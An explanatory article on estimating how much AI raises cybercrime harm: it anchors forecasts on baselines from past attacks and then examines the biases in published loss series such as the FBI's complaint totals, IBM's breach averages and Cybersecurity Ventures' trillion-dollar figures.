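# Using past attack costs to forecast how much AI changes cyber harm

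## What does it mean to anchor an AI cyber forecast on past attacks?

A forecast of AI-enabled cyber harm estimates how much more damage attackers will do because AI systems help them. A model might write a convincing fraudulent email, find a flaw in widely used software, or let one person run a campaign that used to need a team. AI companies, governments and research institutes use such forecasts to decide how thoroughly to test a new model and which safeguards to add. Anchoring a forecast means starting from the harm that attackers cause without AI, which forecasters usually take from records of past attacks, and then adjusting that figure for AI.

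Four terms do most of the work. *Uplift* is the change in attackers' results that access to an AI capability brings. The *baseline* is the yearly harm to expect if attackers gained nothing from AI. The *harm multiplier* is harm with the AI capability divided by the baseline, so a multiplier of 1.2 means 20% more harm. *Added harm* is the difference in dollars a year:

added harm = baseline × (harm multiplier − 1)

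*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the same two inputs, a baseline cost and a percentage change. It puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so an AI-driven rise of 20% would add about $100 billion. If the baseline were $50 billion, the same 20% would add $10 billion. A forecaster therefore needs a defensible baseline as well as a defensible percentage to estimate the added harm in dollars.

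The multiplier can also fall below one, because defenders use AI too. Lukosiute and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI will reduce cybercrime overall.

Forecasts differ in what they mean by attackers who "gained nothing from AI". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) mean attackers who make little or no use of AI. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) mean a world in which AI stops improving. *Global Cybercrime Damages* starts from current losses, which already include whatever AI has contributed so far. A forecaster who estimates a multiplier against a world without AI and then applies it to current losses counts part of AI's effect twice.

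### Four factors, and an example

Murray and colleagues split the harm from any one kind of attack into four factors:

baseline = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, 200 gangs use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each gang tries to attack 50 firms a year, one attempt in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. AI then starts writing the gangs' bait emails, faster than the gangs could and somewhat better.

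| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.0 |
| Harm per year | $100 million | $180 million | 1.8 |

The multiplier is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so the added harm is $80 million. Adding the 50% and 20% rises instead would give $70 million, because it ignores that the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed.

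An attack has to get through several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Suppose a gang gets into 10% of the firms it tries, spreads through the network in half of those, and locks enough files to do damage in 40% of what remains. Its chance of success is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2%. Better emails raise the first figure to 12% and leave the others unchanged, which gives the 2.4%. Because no step can succeed more than 100% of the time, AI can improve a step that already works 40% of the time by a factor of 2.5 at most. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift for steps whose baseline chance exceeds 85%.

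The weak point is that a change in one factor can change the others. If the better odds draw in another 40 gangs, yearly harm rises to $216 million and the multiplier to 2.16. If firms respond to their losses by buying better defences, the multiplier falls again. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, though one would expect more attackers when attacks succeed more often.

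### The outside view and the inside view

The case for starting from past attacks rests on an older argument about forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished between information about the case at hand and statistics on similar cases. To predict the sales of a new novel, for example, a publisher can look at its author, style and plot, and at how novels of that type usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on the details of the case, even when the details are scanty and unreliable, and neglect the statistics.

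An *inside view* forecast is based on the details of the case itself, and an *outside view* forecast is based on how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases are the *reference class*, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the *base rate*. In cyber forecasting, taking the inside view means assessing what a given AI model can do at each step of an attack, while taking the outside view means looking at how often attacks of that kind have succeeded and what they cost.

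Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, describes running into the difference in the 1970s, when he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook. He asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate fell in that range, how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He claims only that a base rate shows roughly where the answer lies, if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

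A building project, for example, finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people who think through a plan tend to underestimate it. Past completion times already include the delays from such mishaps, even ones no planner would have listed. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attribute over-optimistic forecasts to this habit of anchoring on plans and scenarios.

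An attack is also a plan, so Kahneman and Tversky's reasoning suggests that a pure inside view of it will tend to overstate its chance of success. A forecaster who walks through what an AI model could do for an attacker, step by step, may easily overlook obstacles such as a patched server, a quarrel within the gang or a victim with good backups.

None of this means throwing the details away. Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for combining the two views:

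forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the forecaster's predictions and the outcomes. Suppose a publisher thinks a book will sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a rough r of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If r were zero, the publisher should forecast the average.

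For AI uplift, nobody knows r. Murray and colleagues note how little data exists on harm traceable to AI, so forecasters have hardly any outcomes to check their predictions against. That is a reason to stay closer to the base rate than one's impression of a new model would suggest. The argument rests on first principles, though, since Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

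### Which past attacks count as similar?

A narrower reference class leaves out past attacks that are barely comparable to those being forecast, but it may contain too few cases to show the range of what can happen.

Worms, which are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, show how hard it is to choose which past attacks to include. Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. A reference class that goes back that far includes many cases, but security has improved so much since then that lone hackers are largely absent from recent major attacks. A class limited to the major data-damaging worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, is much more relevant, but it has only two cases, and Halstead and Righetti's damage estimates for them differ by a factor of ten,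 at about $1 billion and about $10 billion.

### The objection from novelty

The main objection to anchoring on past attacks is that a new technology may make old cases a poor guide. The attackers in the record were people with limited skill and time, and if AI removes those limits, the attack frequencies that resulted from them no longer hold. Kahneman and Tversky had already acknowledged that a forecast pulled towards the class average will very rarely predict an outcome more extreme than any seen before. They accepted this weakness because a forecaster who tries to predict the exceptions will also raise many false alarms. Their advice is sound for a publisher, but less reassuring when one missed exception could do more harm than all the false alarms together.

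Murray and colleagues admit that their scenarios lean towards attacks that have been common in the past, rather than unprecedented ones such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They defend this choice by saying that they expect such novel attacks to make up only a small share of the risk over their twelve-month horizon. This defence gets weaker as the horizon gets longer, and the field can change a lot even in twelve months. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records about "elite exploits", their term for attack code that takes high-privilege control of widely used software with no action by the victim. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build one in three months of full-time work. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029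 among forecasters. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos model arrived in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative.

The best reply is to take the baseline from past attacks and use judgment only to estimate how much AI multiplies it. Past attacks then only have to resemble attacks without AI, which is a much easier test than resembling AI-assisted ones. Halstead and Righetti set up their survey this way, with one scenario in which AI stops improving and another in which it has reached the elite-exploit mark. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk from data-damaging worms were roughly three to five times higher in the second scenario.

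Estimating a ratio separately is an established forecasting method. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies may be too different to compare by cost, but quite comparable by the percentage by which they exceed their budgets. Bent Flyvbjerg later built a database of major projects for this purpose, and planners have used it for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail, according to the online chapter *The outside view*. The percentage is useful for such projects because there are records of a great many past overruns. Past jumps in what attackers can do are much rarer, so the multiplier remains largely an inside-view judgement, with the weaknesses of that approach.

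The reply also has a limit, because a multiplier can only scale up harm that past attacks have caused. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report on the US power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a blackout that affects around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record, so tripling or quintupling the recorded harm would still fall far short of it. For an attack like that, a forecaster has to estimate the probability and damage directly, and the history of smaller attacks helps only indirectly.

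A more ordinary mistake is to apply a multiplier to a baseline that covers a different set of costs. Businesses' losses and response costs make up about $200 billion of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate. If AI doubled that part and the rest stayed the same, the multiplier for the whole would be 1.4, not 2.

### Whose cost, and what kind of record?

"Attack cost" has two meanings, only one of which belongs in the baseline. It can mean the victim's loss, which includes money stolen or extorted, the cost of investigation and repair, and, on wider definitions, lost business and spending on defence. It can also mean what the attacker spends on tools, skilled labour and time.

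The two can be very far apart. The US National Security Agency developed the exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. After that, the hardest component of the attack was free to anyone able to use it. Within three months attackers had used it in both worms, which caused billions of dollars in losses.

What attackers spend still matters to a forecast, because cheaper attacks can mean more attackers and more attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose 2025 work Murray and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own, measure uplift as a saving for the attacker. They ask experts which steps take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then estimate how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. To convert that saving into added harm, a forecaster also has to know how many more attacks it would fund, which depends on whether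 a lack of money was limiting the attackers.

Records of victims' losses come in two main kinds. A *loss series* is a figure that the same body publishes repeatedly, such as the FBI's yearly total of reported losses, which was $16.6 billion for 2024. A *case study* reconstructs a single attack, as the many accounts of NotPetya do. A series can provide a yearly total and sometimes a trend, but it shows little about how any one attack worked. A case study describes the steps of one successful attack and the damage it caused. Case studies can't show how often attacks happen, because people write them about unusually large attacks. For the same reason, multiplying the average loss in famous cases by the number of all attacks will greatly overestimate total losses.

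### Good enough for what?

All of these records contain errors, but a baseline is good enough if it is precise enough for a stated decision, so the same record can be adequate for one decision and not for another. In the example of the invented gangs, the baseline is $100 million a year and the multiplier is 1.8, which makes the added harm $80 million a year. Suppose an AI company will add safeguards if the added harm reaches $50 million a year. It would make the same decision as long as the true baseline is at least $62.5 million. If the trigger were $75 million instead, a true baseline of $90 million would reverse the decision, because the added harm would be only $72 million.

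Some decisions hardly depend on the baseline. If two AI capabilities would contribute to the same kind of attack, a company deciding which to guard against first can compare their multipliers and ignore the dollar figures. Other decisions require only a rough baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that knowing whether cybercrime costs closer to $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion a year would already help decision makers a good deal, and Halstead and Righetti offer their own results as order-of-magnitude guides.

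Checking a forecast afterwards depends on how consistently the data are measured from year to year. Lukosiute and colleagues judge the existing data too incomplete to reveal a modest AI-driven rise directly. But if a model forecast a tenfold rise and consistent yearly figures showed no effect, Murray and colleagues would treat that as significant evidence against the model.

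## What do the published breach and loss series count, and which way do they err?

Published figures for the cost of cyberattacks range from about $5 million, IBM's average for one breach at one organisation, to $10.5 trillion, a research firm's estimate of what all cybercrime costs the world in a year. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Before using any such figure as a baseline, a forecaster has to know whose losses it includes, what one unit is (a breach, a complaint or a year), which costs count and how the publisher got the data.

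It is easy to quote loss figures without asking what they count or which way they err. *Tracking the unseen*, a paper by Doyle and Moschetta for the United Nations' crime research institute, gives the FBI's figure of more than $16 billion for 2024 and, in the next sentence, an industry alliance's estimate that scammers stole $442 billion worldwide. The second figure is more than 25 times the first, but the FBI's figure covers only complaints that victims, most of them American, chose to file with it. Nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the gap comes from geography and how much from victims who never complained.

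### The FBI's complaint total

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lets anyone report an online crime through its website and totals the reported losses each year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $20.877 billion from 1,008,597 complaints, or $20,699 per complaint. But most people who complain have lost no money. In 2024, according to Lukosiute and colleagues, only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss, so the average loss was about $65,000 among people who lost money, compared with $19,000 across all complaints.

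Fraud makes up 85% of the 2025 total. Investment scams account for $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates an email account to redirect a payment, for another $3 billion. The FBI's separate "cyber threats" group is closer to what most people mean by hacking. It covers data breaches, ransomware, other malware, networks of hijacked computers and the hijacking of phone numbers, which together add up to $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. Hacking's true share is somewhat higher, since some email fraud also begins with a break-in.

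With a split like this, applying a harm multiplier to the wrong set of costs can make a forecast badly wrong. If a new AI model raised losses from break-ins by half, the estimated added harm would be $259 million a year using the five hacking categories, but $10.4 billion using the FBI's whole total.

The ransomware figures are the weakest in the series. The FBI lists 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million in losses for 2025, or about $9,000 per complaint, which is implausibly small for an attack that can shut a company down. The FBI says its loss figure leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and what victims paid outside firms to repair the damage. It also says that some victims report no amount and that the total excludes cases reported directly to its field offices. The FBI's ransomware figure for 2024 was about $12.5 million, but the head of UnitedHealth, an American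 health insurer, told Congress that year that his company had paid a single ransom of $22 million.

Many victims also never report the crime. A former head of IC3 said the complaints for 2016 represented only 10% to 12% of that year's American cybercrime victims. Lukosiute and colleagues could not find the basis for this figure, but they found similar reporting rates elsewhere, with about 14% in an estimate by Britain's National Crime Agency and roughly 10% to 18% for businesses.

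It is tempting to multiply the FBI's total by ten and call the result the true loss. But a reporting rate of 10% describes people, not dollars. If r is the share of victims who report, and k is the average loss of a silent victim divided by the average loss of one who reports, then:

total loss = reported loss × (1 + k × (1 − r) / r)

If r is 10% and k is 1, the $20.9 billion becomes $209 billion. If k is 0.1, meaning silent victims lose a tenth as much on average as those who report, it becomes only $40 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think it plausible that people with larger losses are more likely to report, which would put k below 1, but nobody has measured k well. The FBI's total is therefore almost certainly too low as a count of what Americans lose, but forecasters have to guess k to estimate how much is missing.

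A few smaller errors overstate losses. Victims usually report soon after the crime, and some later get money back from a bank, an insurer or the police. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million of it. Lukosiute and colleagues note that it is unclear whether all the losses in the FBI's data are permanent. Even if the FBI subtracted none of the frozen money, the correction would be only about 3% of the total. The total also includes almost $1.6 billion from complainants outside the United States.

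### The average breach

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data by interviewing staff at organisations that have suffered a breach. According to IBM's press release *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), IBM sponsored and analysed the study, which covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

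The 602 breaches together cost about $3 billion. Estimating a country's yearly total would require the number of comparable breaches there, which the study doesn't provide. The average is the cost when a breach happens, so a company's expected loss for a year also depends on how likely a breach is. A company with a one-in-twenty chance of such a breach in a year would expect to lose about $250,000.

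The costs in IBM's figure barely overlap with those in the FBI's. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes 63% of the average, or about $3.1 million, to lost business and the work of detecting and escalating the breach. Lost business includes sales a company misses because of the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). The company has to estimate those sales because it has no invoices for them.

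The $4.99 million average is probably higher than what breaches usually cost. Organisations choose whether to take part, and those with a security team that can put a price on each stage of a breach are likely to be larger than those without. A dentist's office that lost its patient files is unlikely to be in the sample. On the other hand, IBM has long left the very largest breaches out of its main average, which lowers it substantially. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024*, for instance, covers "mega breaches" in a separate section. Adding a single $100 million breach to this year's sample of 600 would raise the average by about $158,000.

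Insurers' claims files don't rely on memory or guesswork, because somebody had to document each cost before the insurer would pay. NetDiligence, an American cyber-risk firm, collects these files from insurers for its yearly *Cyber Claims Study*. The files cover the costs of investigators, lawyers, customer notification, ransoms, fines and, where the policy includes it, lost income. The study reports firms with under $2 billion in revenue separately, and in recent editions their average incident has cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is a small fraction of IBM's figure, mostly because the firms are smaller.

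Claims data leave out uninsured victims and insured victims whose loss fell below the excess, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. Missing these smaller insured losses makes the average too high and the total too low. For example, three firms each have an excess of $50,000, and their incidents cost $30,000, $80,000 and $400,000. The first firm files no claim. Even if a study adds the excess back to the other two claims, the average comes out at $240,000 instead of $170,000, and the total at $480,000 instead of $510,000. Policy limits and exclusions also cut off part of the largest losses.

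### Ransoms and trillions

Ransoms are easier to trace than most losses because victims usually pay them in cryptocurrency, and anyone can read the blockchain, the public ledger that records the payments. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, identifies the accounts (wallets) that ransomware gangs use and adds up the payments they receive. Its first count for 2024 was about $814 million worldwide, roughly 25 times the FBI's ransomware figure for 2025. The two figures cover different places and years, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

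The Chainalysis total understates ransom payments because it omits wallets that the company hasn't yet linked to a gang. It understates the full cost of ransomware by much more, because it excludes downtime and repairs and counts nothing for victims who refuse to pay. The total is separate from Chainalysis's $51 billion estimate for all cryptocurrency crime in 2024, which includes everything from scams to drug sales.

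The estimates in the trillions come from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm and publisher. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) gives the firm's estimate for 2025 as $10.5 trillion. The estimate includes stolen money, destroyed data, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and legal costs, "plus other factors". Braue doesn't give a figure for any of these costs, a count of incidents or a method.

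The checkable arithmetic behind the 2031 forecast is compound growth. Braue reports an assumption that costs will rise by 2.5% a year, and $10.5 trillion × 1.025⁶ gives the forecast of $12.2 trillion. The starting figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025 is also a projection. Cybersecurity Ventures published it in November 2020, assuming growth of 15% a year from $6 trillion in 2021, and it has not changed since.

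Two comparisons suggest the cybercrime cost figure is much too high. Braue puts US output at around $30 trillion, and Lukosiute and colleagues put world output at 3.8 times that of the US, so cybercrime would cost about 9% of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate, which leaves out indirect costs such as lost revenue and stolen intellectual property, is about $500 billion. For both estimates to be right, those indirect costs would have to total some $10 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues' list of sources with no published method includes the previous year's version of the figure, $9.5 trillion, from the website of the security company eSentire.

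| Series | Whose losses, and the unit | Costs included | Where the data come from | Latest level | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | People and firms that complain to IC3, mostly American; total per year | Mainly money taken | Complaints that victims file online | $20.9 billion (2025) | Low for US losses, and extremely low for ransomware |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations worldwide; average per breach | Detection, response, notification, lost business | Interviews by Ponemon | $4.99 million (2026 edition) | High for a typical breach; gives no total |
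| NetDiligence | Insured firms that make a claim; average per incident | Costs that a cyber policy covers | Insurers' claims files | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars for smaller firms | High for the average incident, low for the total |
| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims who pay; total per year | Ransoms only | Payments into known wallets | About $814 million (2024, first count) | Low for ransoms, far lower for harm |
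| Cybersecurity Ventures | The whole world; total per year | Nearly everything, including reputation | No published method | $10.5 trillion (2025) | Probably far too high |

### Who gains from a large number?

IBM sells security products and links to several of them on the web page for its breach report. On the same page, it reports that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved $1.93 million per breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's report as one that "security teams quietly use to justify next year's budget". So neither IBM nor the people who quote its breach cost figure have much reason to want it lower.

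The incentive is easier to see with Cybersecurity Ventures. Secure Anchor, a security consultancy, sponsored the 2025 report, and Braue quotes the consultancy's founder, Eric Cole, as saying that calling cybercrime a trillion-dollar problem "wakes people up". In the same interview, Cole says the field has never had numbers.

Lukosiute and colleagues say that many vendors' estimates *may* be inflated, because large figures bring publicity, but this incentive isn't evidence that any particular figure was inflated. The sponsor's interest is a stronger reason to doubt Cybersecurity Ventures' figure than IBM's. IBM describes its sample, which readers can question, while Cybersecurity Ventures doesn't show how it reached its figure.

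Press reports also inflate some figures. IBM put the average cost of breaches in which the attackers used AI at $6 million. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026), a trade magazine article, reported this as the average for all breaches, which overstated that average by 20%. Forecasters who take figures from the press rather than from the original source may carry such errors into their forecasts.

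### The typical incident and the average incident

Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate what incidents cost without using a vendor's survey. Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, used a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, compiled for insurers from public sources such as court records and news reports. Fewer than a tenth of the entries included a cost.

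Romanosky found that a typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, about as much as it spent on IT security in a year. That was around 0.4% of the firm's annual revenue, a smaller share than companies commonly lose to theft, fraud and bad debts. He concluded that firms may have sensible reasons for spending modestly on security.

"Typical" here means the median, the middle cost when incidents are ranked by cost. Romanosky's median for data breaches was about $170,000, but the mean was nearly $6 million, about 35 times as much. The mean is so much higher because the distribution of costs has a heavy tail. For example, 99 breaches at $170,000 each and one at $573 million have a mean of $5.9 million, although none of them cost close to that amount.

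IBM's average of $4.99 million is close to Romanosky's mean, which makes it look more plausible than its critics sometimes suggest. However, IBM leaves out the largest breaches, while Romanosky's mean depends on them. Neither mean is a good estimate of what an ordinary victim should expect to lose.

Romanosky's median is useful to a company assessing its ordinary risk, but a forecaster setting a baseline for national harm needs the mean, because total harm is the number of incidents times the mean cost. Multiplying by the median would give $17 million for the hundred breaches above, which cost $590 million. The mean is harder to estimate, however, because it depends heavily on whether the data include one or two huge cases.

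His data are also biased toward severe incidents, because databases of this sort contain incidents that reached the news or that a law forced firms to disclose. Lukosiute and colleagues call this severity selection bias. Small incidents that nobody heard about are missing, so even $170,000 may be too high for the median of all breaches. The 0.4% also includes only the firm's own costs, not what its customers lose when criminals use stolen records to defraud them.

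*Cost of a Cyber Incident*, a 2020 report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared published estimates after separating costs per incident from national totals. This separation removes the gap between millions and trillions, but estimates meant to measure the same quantity still differ by a factor of thirty or more. Median costs per incident ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to nearly $2 million, and means from several hundred thousand to about $20 million. The underlying studies used different firms, periods and lists of costs.

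### Why a cost per record misleads

Estimating a breach's cost from the number of records leaked can give a figure that is far too high. A popular method divides the cost of past breaches by the number of customer records leaked, then multiplies the result by the number of records in another breach. Ponemon Institute's *2017 Cost of Data Breach Study* (2017) for the United States gave $225 per record. That year, attackers stole the details of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. At $225 each, the breach would have cost $33 billion, but Equifax had recorded less than $2 billion in costs by the end of 2019.

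The shortcut fails because costs don't rise in proportion to records. A company needs lawyers, investigators and a public-relations firm whether it has lost a thousand records or a hundred thousand, so the cost per record is higher in a small breach. Ponemon's samples consisted mostly of breaches with tens of thousands of records, so its figure of $225 per record includes a large share of these fixed costs.

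Verizon, the American telecoms company, tested the relationship in its 2015 *Data Breach Investigations Report* with 191 insurance claims from NetDiligence. Dividing total cost by total records gave just 58 cents per record. Its analysts then fitted a curve to the claims instead of using a single rate:

| Records lost | Expected cost | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $25,000 | $250 |
| 100,000 | $475,000 | $4.75 |
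| 100 million | $8.9 million | $0.09 |

On this curve, a tenfold increase in records multiplies the cost by about 2.7. The cost per record is more than two thousand times as high for the smallest breach in the table as for the largest, so no single cost per record could be right for both.

Using 58 cents per record instead of $225 gives a forecast of $85 million for the Equifax breach, less than a tenth of the actual cost. Verizon's curve is even further off, at around $10 million for a breach of that size. The breach was so expensive because of the kind of data Equifax held and how regulators and courts responded, and a count of records doesn't measure either of these.

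The same mistake can enter an AI forecast unnoticed. If AI lets attackers copy databases ten times as large, multiplying records by a fixed cost per record gives ten times the harm, while Verizon's curve gives 2.7 times. If AI instead lets them break into ten times as many firms and take the same number of records from each, the harm does rise about tenfold.

### Is stolen money a loss to society?

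When a scammer takes $10,000 from a pensioner, an economist adding up society's total resources would call it a transfer, because the scammer gains what the pensioner loses. On that strict accounting, the cost of the crime is what it uses up or destroys: the scammer's working time, the bank's investigation, the security measures people buy afterwards, and the honest business that doesn't happen because people stop trusting email.

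Most of the FBI's total and all of the Chainalysis total are transfers. IBM's figure consists largely of resources that a company uses up, but part of its lost business is also a transfer, since a customer who leaves a breached company usually takes the same money to a competitor. The $10.5 trillion figure includes destroyed data and lost productivity, which nobody receives, yet Braue calls cybercrime the greatest transfer of wealth in history. He also treats the whole sum as the income of an imaginary country of criminals and ranks it against the economies of Germany and Japan.

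A forecast of harm to victims should count a defrauded pensioner's loss in full and give the scammer's gain no weight, as most people would. But the forecaster has to use one accounting method throughout, because adding a breached firm's compensation payments to its customers' fraud losses, for example, may count the same dollars twice.

### Does a constant bias cancel out?

Defenders of these series can reasonably answer most of these objections by pointing out that a series that captures the same share of losses every year still measures growth correctly. If the FBI captured only a tenth of losses every year, for example, a 30% rise in the reported total would still mean a 30% rise in the true total. Accurate growth rates would be very useful for an AI forecast, because the harm multiplier is also a ratio.

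The reply needs the bias to stay the same from year to year, since:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × (capture rate this year ÷ capture rate last year)

If the share of losses reported to the FBI rises from 10% to 12%, the reported total rises by 20% even if crime doesn't change. Publicity can raise that share, and so can police officers who routinely send victims to the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 got a few thousand complaints a month in its early days and now gets almost 3,000 a day. More crime explains part of that growth, but part is surely because more people know where to complain.

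Ransom payment totals, by contrast, can fall even when the harm from attacks does not. Braue cites Verizon's finding that the share of ransomware victims who refuse to pay rose from 50% to 64%. The share who paid fell from 50% to 36%, so with the same number of attacks and the same average payment, total ransoms would drop by 28%, even though the victims who refused still had to rebuild their systems. The newest Chainalysis figure also tends to look low beside older ones, because the company raises its past totals as it identifies more wallets.

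IBM's sample changes every year, which affects its average breach cost. Infosecurity Europe's *Why data breaches are costing organisations more than ever* (2026) lists the average as $4.88 million in 2024, $4.44 million in 2025 and $4.99 million in 2026, a fall of 9% followed by a rise of 12%. Comparing only 2024 with 2026 would show a rise of 2% and hide both swings. Without interviews at the same firms each year, or a random sample, it is hard to say how much of each swing comes from changes in breaches and how much from which firms agreed to talk.

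The FBI also changes its crime categories. In 2025 it added one for charity fraud and stopped treating crimes against children as a separate type. It assigns each complaint to a single type, so a break-in that ends in a fraudulent bank transfer is counted as either a break-in or a fraud, depending on how an analyst reads it. Losses in small categories can jump for no visible reason. Reported malware losses rose fourteenfold, from $1.4 million in 2024 to $19.4 million in 2025, while malware complaints only doubled. A few large reports would be enough to cause this.

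Reported losses can understate growth in true losses even if every reporting rate stays fixed. Suppose fraud costs $80 billion a year and victims report 20% of it, while extortion costs $20 billion and victims report 5%. Reported losses are then $16 billion plus $1 billion, or $17 billion. If AI makes extortion 50% more damaging, true losses rise 10%, from $100 billion to $110 billion, but reported losses rise only 3%, to $17.5 billion. Reported losses grow more slowly because the whole increase is in extortion, which victims report less often. AI is quite likely to change the mix of crimes in this way, since it won't help with every kind of attack equally.

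Comparisons over time are most reliable within one type of crime, when the definitions and the method of collecting data stay the same. They are also more reliable for large changes than for small ones. Changes in reporting habits could easily produce a 15% rise in reported email fraud, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling on their own, because the share of cases reported would also have to double.

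## How much does cybercrime cost in a year, and what rise would cross a harm threshold?

No published series covers every victim worldwide, so forecasters have to estimate the yearly global total themselves. The most transparent recent figure is the GovAI estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues, which is about $500 billion with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. From that baseline, a 20% rise would add $100 billion of harm a year, and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion. Both amounts are close to existing *harm thresholds*, the dollar amounts of damage at which a law or a company's safety framework treats a risk as catastrophic or requires action.

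### Earlier attempts at a total

In 2011 Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated for the British government that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of its GDP. The estimate attributed £21 billion of this to companies' losses from espionage and stolen business secrets, a figure that experts and the press widely disbelieved. The Ministry of Defence then asked a group of academics to work out which figures were known and which were guesses.

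*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) divides the cost to society into direct losses to particular victims, indirect losses such as the business banks lose when people are afraid to bank online, and the cost of defence. It keeps criminals' earnings separate, because criminals often earn far less than they cost everyone else. In 2010, for example, one network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam.

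They estimated that tax and welfare fraud, which was moving online, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment card fraud and similar crimes cost tens of dollars, and common scams that exist only because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software, cost tens of cents.

Anderson and colleagues refused to add these figures up because they thought a total would be "entirely misleading" once people quoted it without the caveats. Their table puts tax fraud at $125 billion a year worldwide, a figure extrapolated from British data, and advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay up front for a promised fortune, at $1 billion. A total would therefore depend mostly on whether tax fraud counts as cybercrime.

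Most of the team repeated the exercise seven years later. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that about half of all property crime had moved online and that payment fraud had more than doubled, but that the cost per citizen of each kind of crime was still of the same order of magnitude. Clayton (2020), a co-author, called it "pretty much the same result".

*Net Losses*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS and the security company McAfee, estimated that cybercrime probably costs the world economy more than $400 billion a year. A 2018 successor raised this to about $600 billion. GovAI's figure of $500 billion falls between the two, but they only weakly support it because they include stolen intellectual property, which GovAI leaves out. If the CSIS and GovAI estimates covered the same costs, they would not agree.

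### What GovAI counts

Lukosiute and colleagues started by collecting 27 estimates. Only seven came directly from their sources. The other 20 are the GovAI team's own rough calculations from other people's data, such as complaints to the authorities, surveys, cryptocurrency payments and the earnings of scammers. They judged each method against an ideal formula, summed over every type of crime:

yearly cost = number of potential victims × share who become victims × average cost per incident

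Each method gets at least one of these terms wrong. Complaint data, for example, badly understate the share of people who become victims. Multiplying the FBI's 2024 total by 10 for unreported crime and by 3.8 for the rest of the world gives $631 billion, but if victims reported 90% of their losses, the same calculation would give only $70 billion.

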